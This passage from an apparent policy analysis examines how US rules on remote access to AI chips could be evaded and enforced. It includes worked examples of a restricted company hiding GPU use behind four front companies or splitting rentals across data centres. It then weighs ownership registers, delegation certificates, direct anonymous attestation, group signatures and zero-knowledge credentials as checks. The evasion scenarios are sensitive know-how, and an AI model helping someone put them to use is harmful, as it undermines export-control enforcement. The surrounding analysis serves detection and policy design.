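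BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This check is broader than the headquarters test. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese investor but with no parent company in China might pass the headquarters test and still give P a reason to investigate.

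If a data centre begins to provide significant computing power to a covered company after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. It's arguable whether A makes a "transfer" by giving C a login, since the chips stay where they are. Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

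The threshold is 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with several sites therefore has to work out whether they count as one.

### Four front companies with 250 GPUs each

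TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. NVIDIA rates the H100 model used in eight-GPU servers at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, excluding a speedup for data with many zeros. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each, which is consistent with this result.

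The threshold works out at

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 H100s are just below it and 758 are just above. In whole servers, 94 stay below and 95 exceed it.

Since TPP measures speed, the threshold depends on how many chips a company can use, not on how long it can use them. It's also much lower than the threshold Heim and Egan had supported, 10²⁶ operations for a single training run. They estimated that such a run would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days. With 758 H100s, it would take more than ten years.

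Suppose P has a larger data centre and rents 250 H100s to each of four companies. P has confirmed that none of the four has its headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. C, which has its headquarters in a D:5 country, secretly uses all 1,000 GPUs. C therefore has 15,832,000 TPP, about 32 percent more than the threshold, but P calculates that it provides no computing power to covered companies.

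One front company with 1,000 GPUs would also have kept the count at zero, but using four helps C if P later uncovers some of them.

| Front companies P has traced to C | GPUs P counts | TPP P counts | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 250 | 3,958,000 | No |
| 2 | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| 3 | 750 | 11,874,000 | No |
| 4 | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | Yes |

Even with three of the companies traced to C, P's count would still be eight GPUs short of exceeding the threshold. In practice, P would then have good reason to investigate the fourth company, and choosing not to could be evidence of knowledge.

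When attestation works perfectly, V can collect 1,000 reports with 1,000 different GPU identifiers and confirm that P hasn't counted any chip twice. V then knows how much computing power P is renting out, but not whether it all goes to C.

Heim and Egan discuss a related trick they call structuring, in which a customer divides its work among several providers to stay below a threshold. They suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. This could expose a company that rents from two providers under its own name. It wouldn't expose C, because the front companies have four different names. Comparing lists of beneficial owners would work better, but only if the same person owned more than one of the companies and had disclosed it.

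Network traffic may expose C. If C trains one model on all 1,000 GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange data constantly, so P would see heavy traffic among the machines of four supposedly unrelated customers. The customers would probably also have to ask P for fast connections between their servers. P can notice this without decrypting anything or relying on what the front companies say. The method fails if C runs separate jobs on each group of 250 GPUs, for example to serve an existing model or try out smaller ones.

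Under the threshold as Morrison Foerster describes it, C might not need front companies. It could openly rent 700 H100s, or 11,082,400 TPP, at each of two unlinked data centres. C would then have nearly twice the threshold in total without exceeding it at either site. Better identity checks wouldn't prevent this, because both operators would already know who C was.

### The Megaspeed investigation

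The US investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to establish what happened to a company's chips. The suspicion is that restricted NVIDIA chips may have been diverted to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), which reported no charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA as of 11 November 2026.

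The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account in a joint statement five days later. Commerce began investigating possible export-control violations in 2024, after its own monitoring identified suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

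Diversion remains an allegation. The departments didn't disclose what the visit found and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed as a commercial precaution, which doesn't establish that Megaspeed broke the law. According to a summary in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence, although investigations continue.

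The departments describe a traditional inquiry based on sales records, a visit and an interview. Attestation could help if the dispute is about where the chips are. Investigators could request a fresh report from each chip on the sales list and compare the chip's identifier, and perhaps its physical fingerprint, with the equipment at the site. But even a complete inventory wouldn't settle a dispute about who uses the chips remotely, because counting the GPUs in a building doesn't show who is logged in to them.

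### Ownership registers

One way to find a front company is to look up its owners. If C owns A, an accurate register would show this whatever A told P. This remedy depends on the owners, who supply the information, and on whoever checks it, rather than on the reseller's honesty.

To counter shell companies, Heim and Egan recommend that providers ask customers to identify their beneficial owners and key personnel. They expected this to add little work because the US was about to make companies report their owners to the government. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from that requirement. In any case, a front company can register in a country that keeps no reliable records.

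In 2025, a BIS rule extended restrictions on listed companies to any company they own by half or more. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions risks, explains that BIS adds up the stakes, so two listed companies with 30 and 25 percent would be enough. BIS also treated a significant minority stake as a warning sign and acknowledged "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data". It suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

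Even a perfect register covers only ownership. A could be an independent business that rents GPUs to C. A's owners would be who they claimed to be, but the register would contain nothing about C.

### Contract terms passed down the chain

P can forbid A to supply covered companies and require A to put the same term in its own contracts. B then has to accept the term, as does anyone who rents from B. Regulators have used versions of this. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, required some chip buyers to sign a certification. According to an alert on JD Supra, they had to promise not to transfer the chips outside 18 listed destinations, and renting out cloud access counted as a transfer. For orders above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export.

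These terms take little effort to add, and they're useful when a reseller is careless but honest. A may not have thought about who its customers' parent companies are, and the contract gives it a reason to ask. P can also reserve the right to inspect A's customer records or to cut off A's access immediately after a breach.

But a contract doesn't produce evidence by itself. P has no contract with C, and usually can't enforce A's contract with B. If A is a shell company, P may win damages and find that A has no money. Providers may also accept a signed promise instead of checking. It would be hard for P to rely on A's promise if P had noticed heavy traffic between A's servers and those of three other customers.

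### Fresh checks at each step

Somebody could instead check every new party's identity before it gets access. The question is who should do it.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on customer identification left much of the work to resellers. Heim and Egan describe the executive order behind it, which told the department to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers. Under the proposal, an American provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers maintained a written customer identification program, and end its relationship with any that did not. Commerce had not issued a final version by mid-2025. President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025, but the proposal also rested on an earlier order from 2021.

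The proposal would have covered A if P were American and A foreign. It wouldn't have worked as well for a foreign provider that owns its chips, since its resellers aren't reselling an American cloud service. The November 2026 rule covers such providers because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached the controls to the chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that this is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

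A reseller that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest, because it loses a sale whenever it turns somebody away. P could supervise A by sampling its files, but A chooses which customers to put in the files. V could test A more directly by posing as a covered company and trying to rent GPUs. This would catch a reseller that accepts anyone who pays, but not a front company that exists only to serve C, because the front company would turn V away.

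P or an independent issuer could check B instead of leaving it to A. The result would no longer depend on A's care or skill, and B would find it harder to pass off forged documents. But A still has to disclose that B exists. If A claims to use all the GPUs itself, neither P nor the issuer will know there is a second company to check.

### Delegation certificates

A delegation certificate, which might also name a contractor working for A, can make such claims precise enough for a computer to check. Each company in the chain signs a certificate for the next:

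*d*ᵢ = Sign(*sk*ᵢ, H(*d*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ next company ‖ its public key ‖ chips ‖ end date ‖ resale allowed)

where *sk*ᵢ is the private key of company *i* and *d*ᵢ₋₁ is the certificate that it received. P has no earlier certificate, so it puts a fixed label in that position. P signs *d*₁ for A, A signs *d*₂ for B, and B signs *d*₃ for C. This is an illustrative format, but the certificates that websites use already form chains in a similar way, and an issuer can limit how many more may follow.

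V starts with P's public key and checks each signature in turn. It also checks that every certificate covers only chips listed in the previous one, expires no later than it, and comes from a company permitted to resell. Each recipient should countersign, so that A can't name an innocent company as its customer. A separate identity check has to link each public key to a legal entity and its ultimate parent.

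If the four front companies truthfully named C, V could add up the chips in their certificates and find all 1,000. V could also detect a reseller that promised the same GPUs to two customers for the same hours, if V received both certificates.

Leaving out a certificate is much easier than forging one. Suppose A rents 250 GPUs, signs a certificate for 180 of them to B and keeps 70. The certificates are consistent whether A uses those 70 itself or has secretly sublet them to C. V could require the last company in every chain to sign a statement that it uses the chips itself. A would then have to lie in writing to hide the sublease, but V would still need other evidence to discover the lie.

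Certificates therefore depend on honest resellers, although one dishonest company doesn't make the whole chain useless. If A truthfully names B and B conceals C, V can still trace the computing power to B and investigate there. Without A's certificate, V would have to start with A and all its customers.

P could enforce the certificates by running only jobs signed with the last key in a valid chain, but B could still sign C's jobs or lend C its key.

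Honest resellers may object for a different reason. A's customer list is commercially valuable, and P may compete for the same customers. If A had to show P a certificate for every subtenant, P would learn whom to offer a lower price. A could send the certificates only to V, but then P couldn't check them before starting a job.

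## Showing that a customer was checked without revealing who it is

Customers have their own reason to object to this record-keeping, because anyone who reads a session record that links chip identifiers to A's name can see how many GPUs A runs, in which building and for how long. If A's total suddenly rose from 8 to 1,000, a competitor could guess that A had begun training a new model, and roughly when it would be ready. V needs some of this information but may not need A's name to get it.

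### Direct Anonymous Attestation

The designers of the TPM faced a similar problem with personal computers. Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key that shows it is genuine. If a computer used that key every time it attested, websites could compare their records and track its owner across sites. Giving every TPM the same key would prevent this, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could imitate any of them.

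The Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM standard, first relied on an intermediary called a Privacy CA. The chip generates a new key and uses its endorsement key to prove to the Privacy CA that it is genuine. The Privacy CA then certifies the new key, the only key the verifier sees. But the Privacy CA has to take part in every transaction, and if it shares its records with the verifier, the verifier can identify the chip.

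Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004 to avoid both problems. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, describes the steps:

1. The chip chooses a secret number, *f*.
2. The chip shows an issuer that it is genuine, using its endorsement key. The issuer signs *f* without seeing it.
3. The chip proves to a verifier that it has the issuer's signature on a secret number, without revealing the number or the signature.

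The last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In simplified form, the issuer's signature consists of three numbers, *K*, *e* and *v*, that satisfy

*Z* = *K*^*e* · *R*^*f* · *S*^*v* (mod *M*)

where *Z*, *R*, *S* and *M* are public. The holder can disguise the signature by picking a random *r*, then replacing *K* with *K* · *S*^(−*r*) and *v* with *v* + *er*. The equation still holds because the extra factors cancel. The holder reveals only the disguised *K*, which is different every time, and proves that it knows the other numbers. Even the issuer can't recognise its own signature.

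The chip also sends the verifier a value

*N* = *ζ*^*f*

and proves that this *f* is the one the issuer signed. The base, *ζ*, can be random, in which case nobody can link two of the chip's reports. Or the software can compute the base from a name that the verifier supplies. The same chip then always returns the same *N* for that name, so the verifier can recognise it without learning which chip it is. A verifier that changes the name daily can link reports from the same day but not from different days. If somebody extracts a chip's *f* and publishes it, verifiers can compute the matching *N* and reject it.

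The anonymity was hard to achieve. In *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, Leung, Chen and Mitchell (2007) discuss a flaw that would let an issuer hide identifying information in its certificates and, with a verifier's help, identify users. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen used ProVerif to find another vulnerability in the 2004 scheme, then repaired it.

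NVIDIA's tokens don't offer this anonymity because each one contains the GPU's unique identifier. But DAA isn't limited to TPMs. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) lists graphics chips among the devices that could use Intel's version, and *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2021) drafts a way to fit DAA into the IETF's attestation framework. If GPUs supported it, V could supply one base name a month and count the different values of *N*. A thousand values would mean that a thousand genuine GPUs had responded. V would never see their serial numbers, but it also couldn't check them against P's inventory or NVIDIA's sales records.

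Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) hides a chip's identity. The same mathematics can also hide a company's identity, as A wants, if the issuer checks the company's documents instead of a chip's endorsement key.

### A certified pseudonym

The simplest design for customers resembles the Privacy CA. An issuer checks A and certifies its public key, as it would for a workload key, but the certificate identifies A only by a pseudonym, such as "customer 7041". P then puts the pseudonym in its session records, and A answers V's challenges with the matching private key.

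The issuer knows who customer 7041 is, but V doesn't. V can add up A's use across providers if an independent issuer gives A a single pseudonym to use everywhere, but not if each provider issues its own. Revocation is easy because the issuer only has to cancel the certificate.

The main danger is a leak of the issuer's list, which would link every past record to a name at once. *FC-GUARD* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) describes this problem at cryptocurrency exchanges, where repeated breaches have exposed millions of sensitive records. Once someone links a person to a blockchain address, all of that address's past and future transactions can be traced to that person. A pseudonym also does little to protect the largest customers. Few companies rent 20,000 GPUs, so an outsider might guess the name from the quantity and location.

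### A group signature

With a group signature, any member of a group can sign, and a verifier learns only that some member did. A designated authority, the opener, can find out which one. Here the group would be every customer that has passed the identity check.

Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), in *Short Group Signatures*, give the issuer and the opener separate keys. The issuer has a secret number *γ* and gives customer *i* a private key consisting of two numbers, *x*ᵢ and

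*K*ᵢ = *g*^(1/(*γ* + *x*ᵢ))

To sign a message, the customer picks random numbers *α* and *β* and encrypts *K*ᵢ for the opener:

*T*₁ = *u*₁^*α*, *T*₂ = *u*₂^*β*, *T*₃ = *K*ᵢ · *h*^(*α* + *β*)

The customer adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted value belongs to a valid private key. The values *g*, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *h* are public, but only the opener knows the exponents *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ that turn *u*₁ and *u*₂ into *h*. The opener can therefore compute

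*K*ᵢ = *T*₃ / (*T*₁^*ξ*₁ · *T*₂^*ξ*₂)

and look up the customer. The whole signature takes 192 bytes, although today's security standards would require a longer one.

V would normally see only that a checked customer had signed. If V suspected a particular record, it could ask the opener, perhaps a court, to identify the signer. V couldn't add up A's use, because it couldn't tell that two signatures both came from A. The opener could, but only by opening every customer's signatures.

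To revoke a member, an authority publishes that member's private key. Everyone then uses it to update the group's public key, and the remaining members adjust their own keys to match, which the revoked member can't do. The update has to reach all verifiers at the same time, because anyone could use the published key to fool a verifier that still had the old public key. Boneh and colleagues mention a variant that sends revocations only to verifiers and avoids this problem.

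In the basic scheme, the issuer knows every private key, so A could claim that the issuer forged A's signature. V should prefer the extended version, in which A contributes a secret number that the issuer never sees.

### A zero-knowledge proof of the check

A could also prove that it passed the check without giving anybody the means to identify it later. *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions* (2025) describes such a proof for payments in a central bank's digital currency. The payer proves that it has a valid credential signed by an authority, that it controls the key in the credential, and that some attribute, such as its age, is above a threshold. A's proof to V could cover four statements:

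- A has an unexpired credential from an approved issuer.
- A controls the private key that belongs to the credential.
- According to the credential, neither A nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country.
- The credential's serial number is not on the current list of excluded numbers.

To make the last statement provable, the issuer can sort the excluded numbers and sign each neighbouring pair, with a date. Suppose 120 and 340 are neighbours on the list and A's number is 207. A proves that its number lies between two signed neighbours, without revealing any of the three numbers. An excluded customer can't do this because its number doesn't lie between any two neighbours. The issuer can revoke a credential by adding its number to the next list, but this only blocks new proofs and doesn't help V trace old ones.

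FC-GUARD applies the idea to people who buy cryptocurrency. A user registers once under their real name and receives a credential. For each purchase, the user derives a one-time proof from the credential, and the exchange can't match this proof to the registration or to earlier purchases. The user also encrypts their identity for an auditing authority and proves that they did so correctly, so the authority can act as the opener and identify the user. The prototype ran on desktop and mobile devices with little extra computation.

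These proofs are practical because they concern only a few numbers. Proving in zero knowledge that a particular AI model produced a particular output is much harder. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the overhead for frontier models is still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

Hiding A from P this way would be difficult. Li and colleagues assume that the exchange and the bank don't collude, and don't try to prevent tracing through the network. A cloud customer stays connected for months and pays large invoices, and the US remote-access rule requires data centres to investigate their customers anyway. The proof is more useful for hiding A from V, from a chip manufacturer or from a foreign government.

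| | Pseudonym | Group signature | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify A from what it signs? | The issuer | The opener | Nobody, unless A has to attach its encrypted identity |
| Can V add up use across providers? | Yes, if A has one pseudonym everywhere | Only if the opener opens every signature | No |
| How does revocation work? | The issuer cancels the certificate | An authority publishes the member's key, or notifies verifiers | The issuer adds the credential to a list that every new proof must address |

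### Two accounts that belong to one company

Suppose a rule limited each company to 12,000,000 TPP in total, wherever it rented its chips. (The US threshold counts each data centre, or linked group of data centres, separately.) A rents 400 H100s from P and 450 from another provider, Q:

400 × 15,832 + 450 × 15,832 = 13,457,200 TPP

A's two accounts together exceed the limit, although neither does alone. If A uses unlinkable proofs, V sees only that the account with 400 GPUs and the account with 450 each belong to a checked customer. V would see the same thing if the accounts belonged to two different companies. Better cryptography can't solve this, because any method that showed V that the accounts had the same owner would make them linkable by definition.

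If all customers had to compute *N* from a shared DAA base name, such as "total-2026", A would give the same value to both providers. V could then add the 400 to the 450 without learning A's name. But P knows that this *N* belongs to A, so if P saw Q's records, it would learn how much business A gives a competitor. Both providers should therefore send their records only to V.

V could limit tracking by changing the base name every month, but then it couldn't apply a rule that covers a longer period. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests one such rule, a reporting trigger based on how many restricted chips a customer buys in 12 months.

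The shared base also works only if each company has a single secret *f*. Issuers would have to coordinate so that A didn't get a second credential elsewhere, and A's subsidiaries would have to use A's credential. Front companies with no declared common owner would still get separate credentials.

Another option is to identify only the larger customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a threshold, without looking at customers' data or code. If A exceeds a limit by using two providers, at least one of them must supply more than half the limit. In the example, P supplies 53 percent of the limit and Q supplies 59 percent. A warning at 50 percent would flag both accounts, and V could ask the opener whether they had the same owner. But with ten providers, A could keep every account at about a tenth of the limit.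 Warnings would have to start at about that level, and the opener would have to identify many more honest customers.

Camenisch describes a technique that separates counting from use, which V could adapt into a system of permits:

1. A proves to a counting office that it has a credential, using a base that stays the same all year. The office therefore always sees the same *N*.
2. A asks for permits, each good for 50 H100s for one month. The office grants at most 15 a month for each *N*, or 750 GPUs, which is just below the limit.
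3. Each permit contains a random serial number and the name of a provider. The office signs both without seeing them.
4. A gives the permits to P and Q, which check the signatures and reject any serial number they have seen before.

A needs eight permits to rent from P and nine to rent from Q, so the office refuses the last two. The office learns A's total but not where A rents. P and Q each learn only about the GPUs they supply. For a fixed limit, this is probably the best compromise, although it relies on providers to turn away customers without permits.

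### An existing identity scheme

An issuer could build on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code for legal entities that many companies already have. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million active LEIs. It also reports an overall renewal rate of only 57.1 percent, so an issuer would have to check that a company's entry was up to date.

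The digital version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), is closer to what V needs. GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) explains that it cryptographically binds a person, in a particular role, to an organisation. A could use one to show that the employee who registered its workload key had the authority to do so. The scheme is still young. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* mentions six organisations that joined as vLEI issuers that year. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a prototype for linking financial networks in several countries. (The BIS in that title is the Bank for International Settlements, not the US export-control bureau.)

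A vLEI identifies a company, so it doesn't provide anonymity by itself. An issuer could check A's vLEI and then give A an anonymous credential, using the LEI to make sure A gets only one.

### Named records and their critics

Avellar and Grunewald argue for collecting names. They want exporters to collect high-risk customers' ownership details and screen them against government lists, and they want the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. Investigators could cross-check reports against the registry and look for patterns of smuggling. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, supports a related idea. His talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025) described a bill that would make manufacturers and distributors maintain a database of where their GPUs are. Neither the registry nor the database would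 necessarily include companies that rent chips, so V would still need the providers' records.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the erosion of personal privacy as one of the worst ways AI governance could fail. The essay proposes putting the rules into attested software that runs the AI model. That software could, for instance, require a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity checker, so that neither the service nor an auditor would have to link a person's identity to their data.

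Gloria Z also points out that an attestation covers only one virtual machine, so the operator could start another that skips the checks. If an operator with 10,000 GPUs diverted 1 percent of their capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. An anonymous credential has the same limitation, since it covers only the jobs for which somebody asks to see it.

Trade secrets are a separate concern. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want tamper-resistant hardware to check a developer's workloads automatically, so that auditors don't have to see how the developer's models work. They accept that cloud providers could be trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation, but doubt that rival states would trust any single party with so much information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which presents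 a classifier for spotting AI training, argues that governments are more likely to adopt monitoring if it protects the privacy of law-abiding companies.

Names are particularly useful for finding front companies. If V knew that A had 400 GPUs, it could look A up and might find that A had three employees and no products. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing a customer's declared use with its actual business in this way. An issuer could look A up when A registered, but A might not have rented any GPUs yet. Anonymity also weakens the deterrents to sharing credentials, because fewer people could notice that C is using A's.

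V should therefore probably require signatures that an authority can open, and have that authority identify any customer above a certain size. Small customers would stay anonymous, and V would learn the names of the large ones without publishing them. The opening key would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. Foster suggests splitting a GPU-licensing key among six countries so that any four could use it together. Splitting the opening key the same way would prevent any one government from secretly identifying every customer.
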